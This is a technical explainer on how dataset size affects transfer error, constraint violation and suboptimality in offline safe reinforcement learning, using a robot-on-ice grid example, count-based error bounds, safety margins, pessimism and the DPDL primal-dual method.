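# How Dataset Size Affects the Gap Between Offline-Learned Policies and Real Performance in Safe Reinforcement Learning

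## Learning a safe policy from a fixed dataset

In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its decision rule to collect more reward over time. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns only from a fixed set of records of what another controller did and what happened next, without acting in the environment itself. Safe reinforcement learning also assigns a cost to events such as collisions and sets a limit on the total cost.

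Offline safe reinforcement learning combines learning from a fixed dataset with safety constraints, for settings where trial and error would damage equipment or hurt people. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the examples of clinical trials and online education, where nobody has an accurate simulator of a patient or a student, and a learning program's early mistakes would affect real people. Because the dataset is finite, the reward and cost estimated from it differ from the policy's actual reward and cost in use.

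### A robot, some ice and a pit

In a simple example, a robot starts on a small grid, three cells west of its charging station. The direct route is three moves east, but the second move crosses ice beside a pit, and one time in ten the robot slides into the pit. A detour through the row above takes five moves and avoids the ice. The robot can also stand still. Reaching the station brings a reward of 1, falling into the pit brings a cost of 1, and either event ends the run.

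The robot's cell is the state, its move is the action, and a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. Later rewards are discounted, so a reward t steps after the start has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the detour earns 0.9⁴ = 0.656 because it reaches the station on the fifth move. The direct route reaches the station on the third move in nine runs out of ten, so it earns 0.9² × 0.9 = 0.729 on average. Costs are discounted in the same way, which gives the direct route an expected cost of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the detour a cost of zero.

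The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter, which here is 10. A reward loses half its weight after about 7 steps at γ = 0.9 and after about 70 steps at γ = 0.99.

If the cost budget, the highest expected total cost that a policy may have, is 0.06, the direct route exceeds it. The detour stays within the budget but earns less than a policy that picks the direct route at random two times in three and the detour otherwise. That policy has an expected cost of exactly 0.06 and earns 0.705 on average. Such mixing is normal when there is a budget. Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022) show in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* that some optimal policy uses at most one state-action pair per state plus one more per constraint. Here, the extra pair is the second choice of route at the start.

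The dataset comes from a behaviour policy, the controller in use when the data was logged, which may have been clumsy or unsafe. Each record holds a state, an action, the reward, the cost and the next state. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) tests learning from such a dataset on Frozen Lake, an 8×8 grid with holes. The data came from 5,000 runs of a deliberately poor policy, which, according to the appendix, chose a random action 95% of the time. Stepping into a hole had a cost of 1, and the cost limit was 0.1, about three quarters of the behaviour policy's own cost. The policy learned from this data stayed within the limit and achieved a higher reward and a lower cost than the behaviour policy.

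### The formal problem and the empirical model

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) for moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), a cost c(s,a), a discount factor and a distribution of starting states. For a policy π, write

J_r(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ] and J_c(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ],

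where the sums run over t = 0, 1, 2, … and the expectation is over the runs that π produces. With a budget b, the problem is to maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ b. Several constraints work the same way, and some papers flip the sign and ask for a utility to stay above a threshold.

This constraint limits an average. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call it a soft constraint, whereas a hard constraint forbids violations at every step. On the grid, a budget of 0.06 allows the robot to end up in the pit in some runs. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the constraint stricter by setting b = 0, which rules out any costly event with positive probability because costs are never negative. Many offline methods also limit how far π may stray from the behaviour policy, a condition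 that *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) includes in its statement of the standard problem.

The learner does not know P. The simplest substitute is the empirical model, which replaces each probability by an observed frequency:

P̂(s′|s,a) = N(s,a,s′) / N(s,a),

where N(s,a) counts how often the dataset contains action a in state s, and N(s,a,s′) how often s′ followed. If the log has 20 attempts to cross the ice and one fall, the empirical probability of a fall is 0.05. A planner can then solve the CMDP with P̂ in place of P.

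For a state-action pair that never occurs in the dataset, the formula divides zero by zero, so the transition probabilities have to be chosen some other way. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) spreads the probability evenly over all states. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) sends the process to an extra terminal state, whose value is set to the algorithm's initial value. Both choices keep the estimate well defined but contain no information about the environment.

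### Transfer error, suboptimality and constraint violation

Ĵ_r(π) and Ĵ_c(π) denote the reward and cost predicted for a policy π from the dataset, here using the empirical model.

- Transfer error is prediction minus truth: Ĵ_r(π) − J_r(π) for reward and Ĵ_c(π) − J_c(π) for cost.
- Suboptimality is J_r(π*) − J_r(π), where π* is the best policy that respects the budget.
- Constraint violation is J_c(π) − b when that is positive, and zero otherwise.

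Only transfer error involves the predictions. Suboptimality and constraint violation compare true values with a true optimum and a fixed budget. (Fujimoto and colleagues study the reward side of transfer error under the name extrapolation error, with the opposite sign.)

Suppose the log has 20 crossings with one fall, and at least one record of every other move. The numbers are then:

| Policy | Predicted reward | True reward | Predicted cost | True cost | Suboptimality | Constraint violation |
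|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0.770 | 0.729 | 0.045 | 0.090 | −0.024 | 0.030 |
| Direct two times in three | 0.732 | 0.705 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0 | 0 | 0.049 | 0 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.705 | 0 |

Standing still has no transfer error but is useless. The two-in-three mixture is optimal, although the reward and cost estimated for it from the log are both wrong. The direct route has negative suboptimality because it breaks the budget and so earns more than any policy that keeps to it. A planner would choose the direct route here, because its predicted cost of 0.045 is below the limit of 0.06 and its predicted reward is the highest in the table.

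A log like that is fairly likely. If the true fall rate is one in ten, 20 crossings have about a 39% chance of producing at most one fall, which would clear the direct route for use. With 200 crossings, the route would be cleared only if there were 13 falls or fewer, and the chance of that is about 6%.

### What more data removes and what it leaves

The drop from 39% to 6% reflects a fall in sampling error, the part of transfer error that comes from having too few records. Sampling error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records, provided the new records resemble the old ones and include the pairs that matter. Other sources of error may not shrink at all as the dataset grows.

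One is missing coverage. Coverage means how well the dataset represents the states and actions that a given policy would visit, and the usual measure is the concentrability coefficient. Let d^π(s,a) be the share of its discounted time that policy π spends on the pair (s,a), and d^D(s,a) the share of that pair in the dataset. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, define the coefficient of π as

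C^π = max over (s,a) of d^π(s,a) / d^D(s,a).

If a policy spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the data, the ratio for that pair is 10. The coefficient is also 10 if no other pair has a larger ratio. In a log of 10,000 records, 100 would contain that pair, compared with about 1,000 in a log of the policy's own behaviour. The coefficient can't fall below 1, because both sets of shares add up to one. For an optimal policy, it is usually written C*. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that C* can't be computed exactly from the data, because it depends on the optimal policy, which nobody knows yet.

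Learning slows as C* grows and stops when C* is infinite. If the robot's previous controller never entered the upper row, its logs cannot show that the detour is free of ice, however many there are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports the general result from Rashidinejad and colleagues that no algorithm can guarantee a better outcome than the behaviour policy's when C* is infinite.

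Even when the dataset covers the best policy well, a method can choose a worse one if it takes its estimates for other actions at face value. Chen, Chi and colleagues give an example with two actions whose noisy rewards average 1 and 0. The log has N−1 samples of the good action and one of the bad, so C* is almost exactly 1. A learner that picks the action with the higher observed average still loses at least 0.075 in expected reward, however large N is, because the single sample of the bad action is sometimes higher than the good action's average. The standard remedy is pessimism, which scores rarely seen actions by the low end of their plausible reward and the high end of their plausible cost.

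Fujimoto and colleagues found the same problem at a larger scale. They trained two copies of one algorithm on the same million-step log of a simulated hopping robot. The first copy generated the log as it learned. The second learned from the log without adding to it, and performed significantly worse in every trial. When an algorithm that can act overestimates the value of an unfamiliar action, it tries the action and corrects its estimate after a worse-than-expected result. An algorithm learning offline cannot try the action, so it never gets this correction.

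More data may not correct the error from a wrong model class. When there are too many states to count, a learner represents values with a parameterised family of functions, which may not fit. In Le and colleagues' error bound for estimating a policy's cost, one term falls as records accumulate, but another, which measures how badly the family represents a one-step update of the estimate, does not depend on the number of records. Estimation can fail even when the family contains the true value function. Jiang and Xie recall a 1996 result in which a standard estimation procedure diverges with such a family, a linear one with a single parameter, despite infinite data and exact optimisation.

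The theory also assumes that the recorded next states came from the same P that the policy will face, but the environment can change. For example, every log might date from a winter in which the robot fell one time in ten, while wet ice in spring makes it fall three times in ten. As more winter logs are added, the predicted cost of the direct route will converge to 0.09, but the true cost in spring will be 0.27.

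### Slack, and why the cost side is harder

One more property of the problem matters before any data arrive. A CMDP has slack, or satisfies Slater's condition, if some policy meets every constraint with room to spare. Let φ be the room, the budget minus the lowest achievable cost. On the grid the detour costs nothing, so φ = 0.06. (Chen, Zhang and Wen divide by the effective horizon, which would make it 0.006.)

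*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) calls the slack condition mild, but its own bounds on lost reward and on violation grow in proportion to one over the slack. For offline learning, Chen, Zhang and Wen prove that no algorithm can guarantee zero constraint violation without slack. For example, twenty clean records of a move along the upper row can't rule out a 1% chance of slipping there, and with a budget of zero even 1% is too much. With slack, a learner can aim below the budget to leave room for error, but the reward it gives up grows as φ shrinks. A budget of zero never leaves slack, because costs can't be negative. Data can sometimes establish that slack exists. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), which concerns learning from human preferences, takes the policy that looks safest, subtracts the estimation error from its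 estimated slack, and counts the slack as established if the result is positive.

The grid also shows why a cost limit makes offline learning harder than reward alone. Without the budget, the direct route is the best policy. The lucky log with one fall in 20 overstates that route's reward by 0.041, but the planner's choice is still correct, so the error has no consequences. With the budget, the same log produces a policy whose cost is 50% over the limit. An unlucky log with four falls would push the planner to the detour, which loses 0.049 in reward but keeps the robot out of the pit. The predictions of both reward and cost now have to be accurate, and underestimating the cost does physical harm. For this reason, *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) ranks compliance with the limit ahead of reward when comparing algorithms.

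Whether a policy learned offline meets its cost constraint has to be estimated. Le and colleagues note that in supervised learning, one can test a constraint by running the training data through the finished classifier. In offline reinforcement learning, the new policy visits states in different proportions from the policy that collected the data, so its cost has to be inferred. Many algorithms repeat this inference during training because they adjust a penalty on cost according to how far the current policy exceeds the budget. Ko and colleagues observe that the dataset may hardly cover the intermediate policies, even when it covers the final one well.

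Staying close to the behaviour policy is of limited help. Xu and colleagues point out that if the log contains both safe and unsafe driving, a policy that imitates all of it may learn the unsafe driving too. Removing the unsafe runs makes the imitation safe but discards many of the high-reward transitions, some of which a safe policy could have used.

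## Deriving an error bound from transition counts

When there are few enough states to count the visits to each state-action pair, those counts suffice to bound the transfer error of any policy. Let S be the number of states and A the number of actions. Suppose the learner knows the rewards and costs, which lie between 0 and 1 per step, so only the transition probabilities need estimating.

### From counts to transition probabilities

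Take one state-action pair with n records. The L1 error of its estimated next-state distribution is the sum of the absolute errors of the individual probabilities,

‖P̂ − P‖₁ = Σ |P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)|,

which can't exceed 2. If the log shows one fall in 20 crossings of the ice and the true rate is one in ten, the probability of falling and the probability of getting across are both off by 0.05, so the L1 error is 0.1.

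This error always equals twice the largest discrepancy between P̂ and P over sets of next states. For a single set, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far the average of n independent observations strays from its mean) puts the chance that P̂ overstates the set's probability by ε/2 or more at no more than exp(−nε²/2). There are 2^S sets, and two of them, the empty set and the full one, can never be wrong. Adding up the chances for the rest gives an inequality that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003:

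Pr(‖P̂ − P‖₁ ≥ ε) ≤ (2^S − 2) · exp(−nε²/2).

The bound has to hold for all S·A pairs together. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, so it is enough to allow each pair a failure probability of δ/(S·A). Solving for ε gives the form in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016): with probability at least 1−δ, every pair has an L1 error of at most

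ε = √( 2·log(2^S·S·A/δ) / n ).

Zhang (2025) uses a simpler method in *Lecture 2b*, bounding each next-state probability separately and adding up the S errors. The error bound then grows with S instead of √S. With ten states, two actions and δ = 0.1, it is about four times as large, so the same accuracy requires 17 times as much data.

Lopsided distributions are easier to estimate. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) restates Weissman's inequality with an exponent that depends on how lopsided the true distribution is. A crossing that fails one time in ten needs 27% fewer records than the formula above implies, and one that fails one time in a hundred needs 57% fewer. The true distribution is unknown, though, so the learner can't simply use these lower counts. Mardia and colleagues also prove a new inequality,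 but it helps only when the number of possible next states is about as large as the number of records.

In a log of whole runs, the visit count n is random rather than fixed and can depend on the recorded outcomes, because how often a robot reaches the ice depends on where its earlier moves took it. Zhang points out that applying Hoeffding's inequality then requires a further union bound over the possible values of n. For ten states, two actions and a log of 20,000 records, this makes ε about a third larger. Jiang and Xie avoid this by treating every record as an independent draw, a common simplification.

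### From transition probabilities to values

The simulation lemma converts an error in the transition probabilities into an error in predicted reward or cost. Kearns and Singh introduced it in work on exploration, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a short proof.

Fix a policy π. Let V(s) be its expected discounted cost from state s in the real environment and V̂(s) the same quantity in the empirical model. Both lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The cost from a state is the cost of the next step plus the discounted cost from wherever that step leads, so

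V = c + γPV and V̂ = c + γP̂V̂,

where c, P and P̂ are averages over the actions that π takes. Subtracting one from the other gives

V − V̂ = γ(P − P̂)V + γP̂(V − V̂).

The first term is the error from a single step. P and P̂ both add up to one, so subtracting a constant from V changes nothing. Subtracting the midpoint of its range leaves numbers no larger than 1/(2(1−γ)), and the term is then at most γε/(2(1−γ)). The second term is at most γ times the largest value error in any state. If Δ is that largest error, then Δ ≤ γε/(2(1−γ)) + γΔ, and therefore

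Δ ≤ γε / (2(1−γ)²).

At each step, P̂ can misplace up to ε/2 of the probability. Each misplaced unit changes the discounted total by at most its full range, 1/(1−γ), and the effective horizon is about 1/(1−γ) steps. The lemma depends only on the error in P̂, so the same bound covers the reward and any number of costs, and adding a constraint requires no extra data. If the per-step costs are also estimates, with errors of up to ε_c, the bound grows by ε_c/(1−γ).

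### The square-root rate and the horizon

For S = 10, A = 2, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, values lie between 0 and 10. The logarithm is about 12.2, and the lemma multiplies the L1 error by 45.

| Records per pair | Records in total | L1 error | Bound on value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.156 | 7.0 |
| 4,000 | 80,000 | 0.078 | 3.5 |
| 100,000 | 2 million | 0.016 | 0.70 |
| 5 million | 100 million | 0.0022 | 0.10 |

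A bound of 7 is useless here because guessing 5 for every policy, without looking at the data, gives an error of at most 5. The bound drops below 5 only with about 2,000 or more records per pair.

Because n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as much data, and reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as much. Raising the confidence level takes much less additional data, since δ appears only inside the logarithm. With n fixed, cutting the failure probability from 10% to 0.1% raises the bound by 17%.

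The totals in the table assume that the records are spread evenly across pairs. If they aren't, n has to be the count of the rarest pair. If one pair makes up 0.1% of the records, reducing the bound to 0.1 takes 5 billion records in total. If a pair never occurs, there is no bound.

The horizon affects the data requirement even more than the accuracy does. The value error grows with the square of the effective horizon, so the number of records needed grows with its fourth power, as in the corresponding result in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. Moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 raises the multiplier from 45 to 4,950, and an error of 0.1 would then require 60 billion records per pair. Part of that increase comes from the wider range of values, which now runs to 100, but even when the allowed error is 1% of the range in both cases, the longer horizon requires 121 times as many records.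 For this reason, Jiang and Xie object to the common practice in neighbouring fields of reporting only how a bound depends on the accuracy and treating everything else as a constant.

### Why the chosen policy looks safer than it is

So far π has been any fixed policy. But a planner picks its policy using the same data that produced the predictions, which changes the statistical analysis.

Suppose ten policies each have a true cost of 10.5 against a budget of 10 (the horizon is longer here, so costs can exceed 10). Each has an independent, unbiased cost estimate from the data, with a standard deviation of 1. Each policy has a 31% chance of appearing to meet the budget, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69¹⁰, or about 97%. The lowest of the ten estimates is about 9.0 on average. Although every estimate is unbiased before selection, a planner that accepts only policies with predicted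 costs below 10 will underestimate the cost of any policy it accepts in this example, because every true cost is 10.5.

The probability falls quickly with more data. Four times as much data halves the standard deviation and lowers the probability to 82%, and sixteen times as much lowers it to 21%. With a hundred times as much, a policy would need an error of five standard deviations to be wrongly accepted, and the probability falls to about three in a million.

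The errors of real candidates are less independent than this, because policies that share most of their moves also share most of their estimation errors. If all ten errors were identical, the probability would be 31%, the same as for one policy. But a planner usually has far more than ten candidates. The ten-state example has 1,024 deterministic policies and infinitely many randomised ones.

Jiang and Xie explain that supervised learning usually handles this problem by either widening the error bound so that it holds for every candidate at once or testing the winner on data held back from training. The count-based bound already does the first, because its probability statement concerns only the transition estimates. If every estimated row is within ε of the true row, the simulation lemma applies to all policies at once, including the one the planner picks afterwards. That policy may still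 look safer than it is, but by no more than the bound.

### A safety margin and what it costs

Write B for the bound on value error. A planner that requires Ĵ_c(π) ≤ b may return a policy whose true cost is as high as b + B. The remedy is to plan against the lower budget b − B. The chosen policy π̂ then satisfies

J_c(π̂) ≤ Ĵ_c(π̂) + B ≤ (b − B) + B = b,

with probability at least 1−δ. This B is the safety margin. DPDL, the method of Chen, Zhang and Wen, also lowers the budget during training. Some methods for safe policy improvement instead keep the baseline policy's action wherever a pair has too few visits.

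How much reward the margin costs depends on the slack. Let π₀ be a policy with cost b − φ and π* the best policy within the budget. Choose between them at the start of each run, taking π₀ with probability α and π* otherwise. The expected cost of the mixture is at most b − αφ. To be sure that the mixture passes the planner's test, its true cost must be at most b − 2B, because the prediction may overstate it by B. That requires α = 2B/φ, which is possible only if φ is at least 2B. The mixture gives up

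(2B/φ) · (J_r(π*) − J_r(π₀))

of reward compared with π*. The planner returns a policy that looks at least as rewarding as the mixture, and the errors in the two reward predictions can cost at most another 2B. (Without a budget, that 2B would be the whole loss.) The suboptimality of π̂ is therefore at most

2B + (2B/φ) · (J_r(π*) − J_r(π₀)).

The second term accounts for the reward given up for safety, and it is proportional to the margin divided by the slack. In the ten-state example, suppose the budget is 3 and some policy has zero cost, so φ = 3. With 1,000 records per pair, the margin of 7 is larger than the budget, so no policy qualifies. The guarantee limits the reward loss to 6.1 out of 10 with 100,000 records per pair, and to 0.87 with 5 million.

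On the icy grid the margin works with much less. The lucky log, with one fall in 20 crossings, understates the cost of the direct route by 0.045. A margin of that size lowers the planner's budget from 0.06 to 0.015, so it takes the direct route one time in three. The true cost is 0.03, half the real budget, and the reward is 0.680, which is 0.024 below the optimum. Without the margin, the same log led to a cost of 0.09. The slack of 0.06 is less than twice the margin, so the general argument gives no guarantee here. The margin still works because the predicted cost of the detour has no error.

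The mixing argument also explains why two published data requirements differ. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) assumes that the learner can sample any state-action pair at will. The number of samples needed grows as 1/(1−γ)³ if the policy may violate its constraints by as much as the permitted reward loss, and as 1/((1−γ)⁵φ²) if it may not violate them at all. Apart from a factor for the number of constraints, the second requirement is larger by 1/((1−γ)²φ²), as the derivation predicts. One unit of margin can reduce the reward by up to 1/((1−γ)φ) units, so the margin has to be smaller by that factor. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, the data requirement grows by the square of the factor. With γ = 0.9 and a slack of φ = 1, ruling out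 violations takes a hundred times as much data.

### Where the derivation is loose

The grid shows how pessimistic the basic bound can be. The L1 error on the ice is 0.1. The robot incurs its cost on arrival in the pit, so the leading γ drops out of the lemma. The lemma then bounds the cost error by 0.1/(2 × 0.01) = 5, while the actual error is 0.045.

The difference has two causes. First, the lemma assumes that the largest transition error occurs at every step. The robot crosses the ice only once, on its second move, and spends 9% of its discounted time there. Weighting the error by that share reduces the bound from 5 to 0.45. Second, the lemma assumes that a wrong next state can change the total cost by 10, the full range. On the grid, a fall costs 1 and ends the run, and correcting for that gives exactly 0.045.

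*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* proves a general bound that weights each state's error by how often the policy visits that state. State-action pairs that the policy never uses therefore don't affect the bound, however rare they are in the log. A planner can't compute the weights exactly, because they depend on the true transition probabilities.

Another source of slack is the way the lemma lets errors accumulate. It charges a fresh error at every step without noticing that probability already in the wrong place can't go wrong a second time. Lobel and Parr track the probability that the model and the environment still agree on, which shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − ε/2 per step, and obtain

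Δ ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)).

This lowers the bound from 7.0 to 4.1 with 1,000 records per pair, but only from 0.70 to 0.66 with 100,000, so most of the benefit comes where the bound is too large to be very useful.

No general bound in terms of ε alone can be tighter, because Lobel and Parr construct a case where the error equals this bound. In a version of their example stated in terms of cost, a machine is stuck in a state with a cost of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10. The model wrongly gives it a 7.8% chance per step of escaping to a state with no cost, and so predicts a total of 5.9. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this result that further progress has to come from changing how a model learns, not from a tighter analysis of the lemma.

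A model built from counts, however, allows a tighter bound than ε alone gives. The L1 bound has to hold for every possible value function, which introduces the factor 2^S. For one value function fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly and the factor disappears. That would save half the data with ten states and about 98% of it with a thousand. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* uses this for the value function of the true optimal policy, which doesn't depend on the data. It also uses the fact that the return over a run has a limited range, so the outcomes of the steps can't all be as uncertain as the basic bound assumes. This reduces the growth of the error from the square of the effective horizon to its 1.5 power, and the textbook gives a matching lower bound.

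Bounding the cost of a policy chosen from the data takes more care because the policy's value function depends on the data. Buckley and colleagues get the power of 1.5 for such policies by adding small random amounts to the rewards and rounding the penalties on cost, which leaves a finite number of problems for a union bound to cover. However, their constants are large. In the ten-state example with 100,000 records per pair, their bound on the cost error is at least 4.3, compared with 0.70 from the basic derivation. Their bound becomes smaller only when the effective horizon is above about 400, so the basic bound is better for a small problem with a short horizon.

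### A count-based bound for budgets set at run time

In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) apply count-based bounds to their method TREBI, which lets the budget change after training. TREBI trains a diffusion model, a generative model that turns random noise into realistic data, to produce whole runs like those in the log. In use, it steers the generated runs towards high reward and a cost below the current budget, carries out the first action, and plans again with the remaining budget. Every run is supposed to stay within the budget, which is a stricter constraint than keeping the average cost within it.

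For reward, the difference between the return of the generated runs and the policy's true return is, with probability at least 1−δ, at most

(2R/(1−γ)) · [ (1−γ^(L+1))·√(Lκ/2) + E Σ γ^t·C_T/√N(s_t,a_t) ],

where R is the largest reward per step, L the maximum length of a run, and C_T a constant from the concentration inequality. κ limits how far the distribution of planned runs may move from that of the logged runs, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The sum over counts is a weighted simulation lemma. It averages over runs in the empirical model, so the learner can compute it from the data once it has a value for C_T. Quadrupling every count halves it.

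The term with κ doesn't shrink with more data. It arises because steering towards good outcomes can produce runs in which chance events turn out better than they would in reality. Lin and colleagues show that it vanishes in deterministic environments. In a random environment with runs of 200 steps, it exceeds the largest possible difference in return once κ reaches 0.01. But their method also needs at least a fraction e^(−κ) of the logged runs to be within the budget, which is 99% for κ = 0.01. In such an environment, the reward bound is therefore informative only if nearly all of the logged behaviour was safe.

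For cost, they show that a run generated under budget b has a true cost of at most

b + Σ γ^t·C_c/√N(s_t,a_t).

This bound resembles the safety margin in reverse, with the overrun shrinking as the counts grow, but its proof includes only the error in the estimated cost of each state-action pair, not the error in the transitions. The bound holds for a run that goes as planned. On the icy grid, a planned run that crosses the ice safely has a predicted cost of zero, and the formula adds nothing because the cost of a fall is known exactly. But the real robot slides into the pit on that move one time in ten. Each fall has a discounted cost of 0.9, and replanning afterward is too late to prevent it. Where outcomes are random, the guarantee therefore needs a term for transition error, like the one in the simulation lemma.

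Lin and colleagues trained TREBI on 1.9 billion bidding records and tested it for ten days on a live advertising platform, where 14.7% of its runs broke their constraint. The four methods they compared it with had violation rates between 18.7% and 22.9%.

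## How much data is needed when states can be counted

The count of the rarest state-action pair limits how tight an error bound built from transition counts can be. Real logs usually have rare or missing pairs because the old controller avoided certain actions. Pessimism makes guarantees possible with such logs.

### Pessimism in a log with two actions

Suppose a log contains 1,000 trials of action A, with an average reward of 0.7, and two trials of action B, both with the maximum reward of 1. A learner that compares averages picks B, even though two trials could easily both be lucky.

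A pessimistic learner compares the low ends of the plausible values. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true mean of an action with n trials is at least

average − √( log(1/δ) / (2n) )

with probability 1−δ. For δ = 0.05, the deduction is 0.04 for A and 0.87 for B. The low ends are therefore 0.66 and 0.13, and the learner picks A. B would need 14 perfect trials to overtake it.

For costs, the learner uses the high end. Suppose that A caused an accident in 20 of its 1,000 trials, B caused none in its two, and the accident rate must stay below 0.1. The high ends are 0.06 for A and 0.87 for B, so only A qualifies. B would need about 150 trials without an accident to qualify. This caution is a mistake if B actually always earns a reward of 1 and never causes an accident, because the learner then loses 0.3 per trial by staying with A.

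In problems with many steps, a pessimistic planner subtracts a similar penalty from the value of every state-action pair, inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the pair appears in the dataset, and then plans as usual.

### Covering one policy instead of all of them

Let L(π) be the low-end estimate of a policy's reward, and let w(π) be the most by which it can understate the truth, so that J_r(π) − w(π) ≤ L(π) ≤ J_r(π) for every policy. The learner returns the policy π̂ with the highest L. Then

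J_r(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*) ≥ J_r(π*) − w(π*).

The suboptimality of π̂ is at most w(π*), even if the data cover other policies poorly. A learner that maximises the plain estimate can be suboptimal by as much as the estimate's error for π* plus its error for π̂. Guarantees for such learners therefore require data that cover every policy they might pick. Chen, Zhang and Wen point out that the guarantee of Le and colleagues for constrained problems depends on this much stronger assumption.

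With a cost budget, the data must also cover a policy whose cost is well below the limit. The best policy, π*, often uses the whole budget, so the upper estimate of its cost exceeds the limit and it fails the pessimistic test. The learner can instead use a mixture of π* and the lower-cost policy. Chen, Zhang and Wen therefore assume that the data cover such a policy. On the icy grid, the log must include a harmless alternative to crossing the ice, such as the detour or standing still.

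To reduce its total error to ε, the learner needs roughly N·C*/ε² records, where N is the number of state-action pairs that π* uses. This estimate ignores any factors that depend on the horizon. Suppose π* spends a share d of its time on one pair. A log of m records then contains that pair at least about m·d/C* times, so the estimate for it has an error of about √(C*/(m·d)). Weighting that error by d gives the pair's contribution to the total error, about √(d·C*/m). Because the shares add up to one, the contributions of all N pairs total at most about √(N·C*/m). Setting this total to ε and solving for m gives the number of records above.

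Without constraints, some best policy takes a single action in each state, so N equals the number of states S. For this case, Chen, Chi and colleagues also give the horizon factor. A pessimistic planner needs about S·C*/((1−γ)³ε²) records to come within ε of the best reward. With fewer than some constant multiple of that number, every method has at least a one-in-four chance of missing the target on some problem. For tasks with a fixed number of steps H, the first guarantee under single-policy coverage allowed an error of order √(H⁵SC*/n) after n runs. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) lowered it to √(H³SC*/n), which is optimal.

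### How DPDL works

For constrained problems, Chen, Zhang and Wen come close to these rates with deviation-controlled primal-dual learning (DPDL). They state each constraint as a utility whose discounted total must be at least zero. A cost c with budget b becomes the utility (1−γ)b − c. Because (1−γ)b per step adds up to b over a discounted run, the total utility is b − J_c(π), the unused part of the budget. Rewards and utilities lie between −1 and 1.

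DPDL searches over visit frequencies rather than policies. The visit frequency ν(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. Reward and cost are simple sums, J_r = Σ ν(s,a)·r(s,a) and J_c = Σ ν(s,a)·c(s,a). A set of non-negative frequencies belongs to an actual policy exactly when the visits to every state s′ balance:

Σ_a ν(s′,a) = ρ₀(s′) + γ · Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a)·ν(s,a),

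where ρ₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. Maximising reward subject to these equations and the budgets is a linear program. To read off the policy, DPDL divides each ν(s,a) by the total for its state. On the icy grid, the best policy makes 0.6 discounted crossings of the ice, and each has an expected cost of 0.1, which adds up to 0.06, the whole budget.

The learner doesn't know P, so DPDL rewrites the sums as averages over the log, in which each record has the weight ν(s,a)/μ(s,a). Here μ(s,a) is the pair's share of the log. A rare pair can have an enormous weight, and a few lucky records of it could then decide the outcome. DPDL therefore considers only frequencies with

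(1−γ)·ν(s,a) ≤ ψ·μ(s,a) for every pair,

where ψ is a guess at C*. It also limits the sum of the ratios (1−γ)ν/μ over all pairs to N·ψ. A policy that uses only N pairs and respects the individual caps meets this limit automatically.

The caps serve the same purpose as deductions in other pessimistic methods, since the new policy never visits a pair that doesn't occur in the log. If crossings make up 1% of the robot's log and ψ is 5, the new policy may spend at most 5% of its time on them. The best policy spends 6%, so this ψ is slightly too low. Because μ is also unknown, DPDL first estimates it by counting pairs in a separate batch of records and raises very small shares to a fixed minimum.

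DPDL also lowers each budget by a safety margin of κ = 5φε. Here and in the rest of the DPDL results, φ measures slack per step, meaning that some policy's cost is at least φ/(1−γ) below every budget. With γ = 0.9 and φ = 0.5, that policy's cost is at least 5 below every budget. Chen, Zhang and Wen assume that the user knows such a φ.

The last ingredient is a way to solve the linear program from individual records. DPDL attaches a price λ to each cost constraint and a number V(s) to each state's balance equation. It then goes through the log one record at a time. A record of action a in state s, followed by state s′, leads to three changes:

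- The visit frequency of (s,a) rises if r + γV(s′) − V(s), plus the utilities multiplied by their prices, is positive. It falls if the total is negative.
- The price of a constraint rises if the record's cost is above the per-step allowance under the lowered budget, and falls if it is below.
- V shifts so as to penalise any imbalance between arrivals at a state and visits to it.

At the end, DPDL averages the visit frequencies from all iterations and turns the average into a policy.

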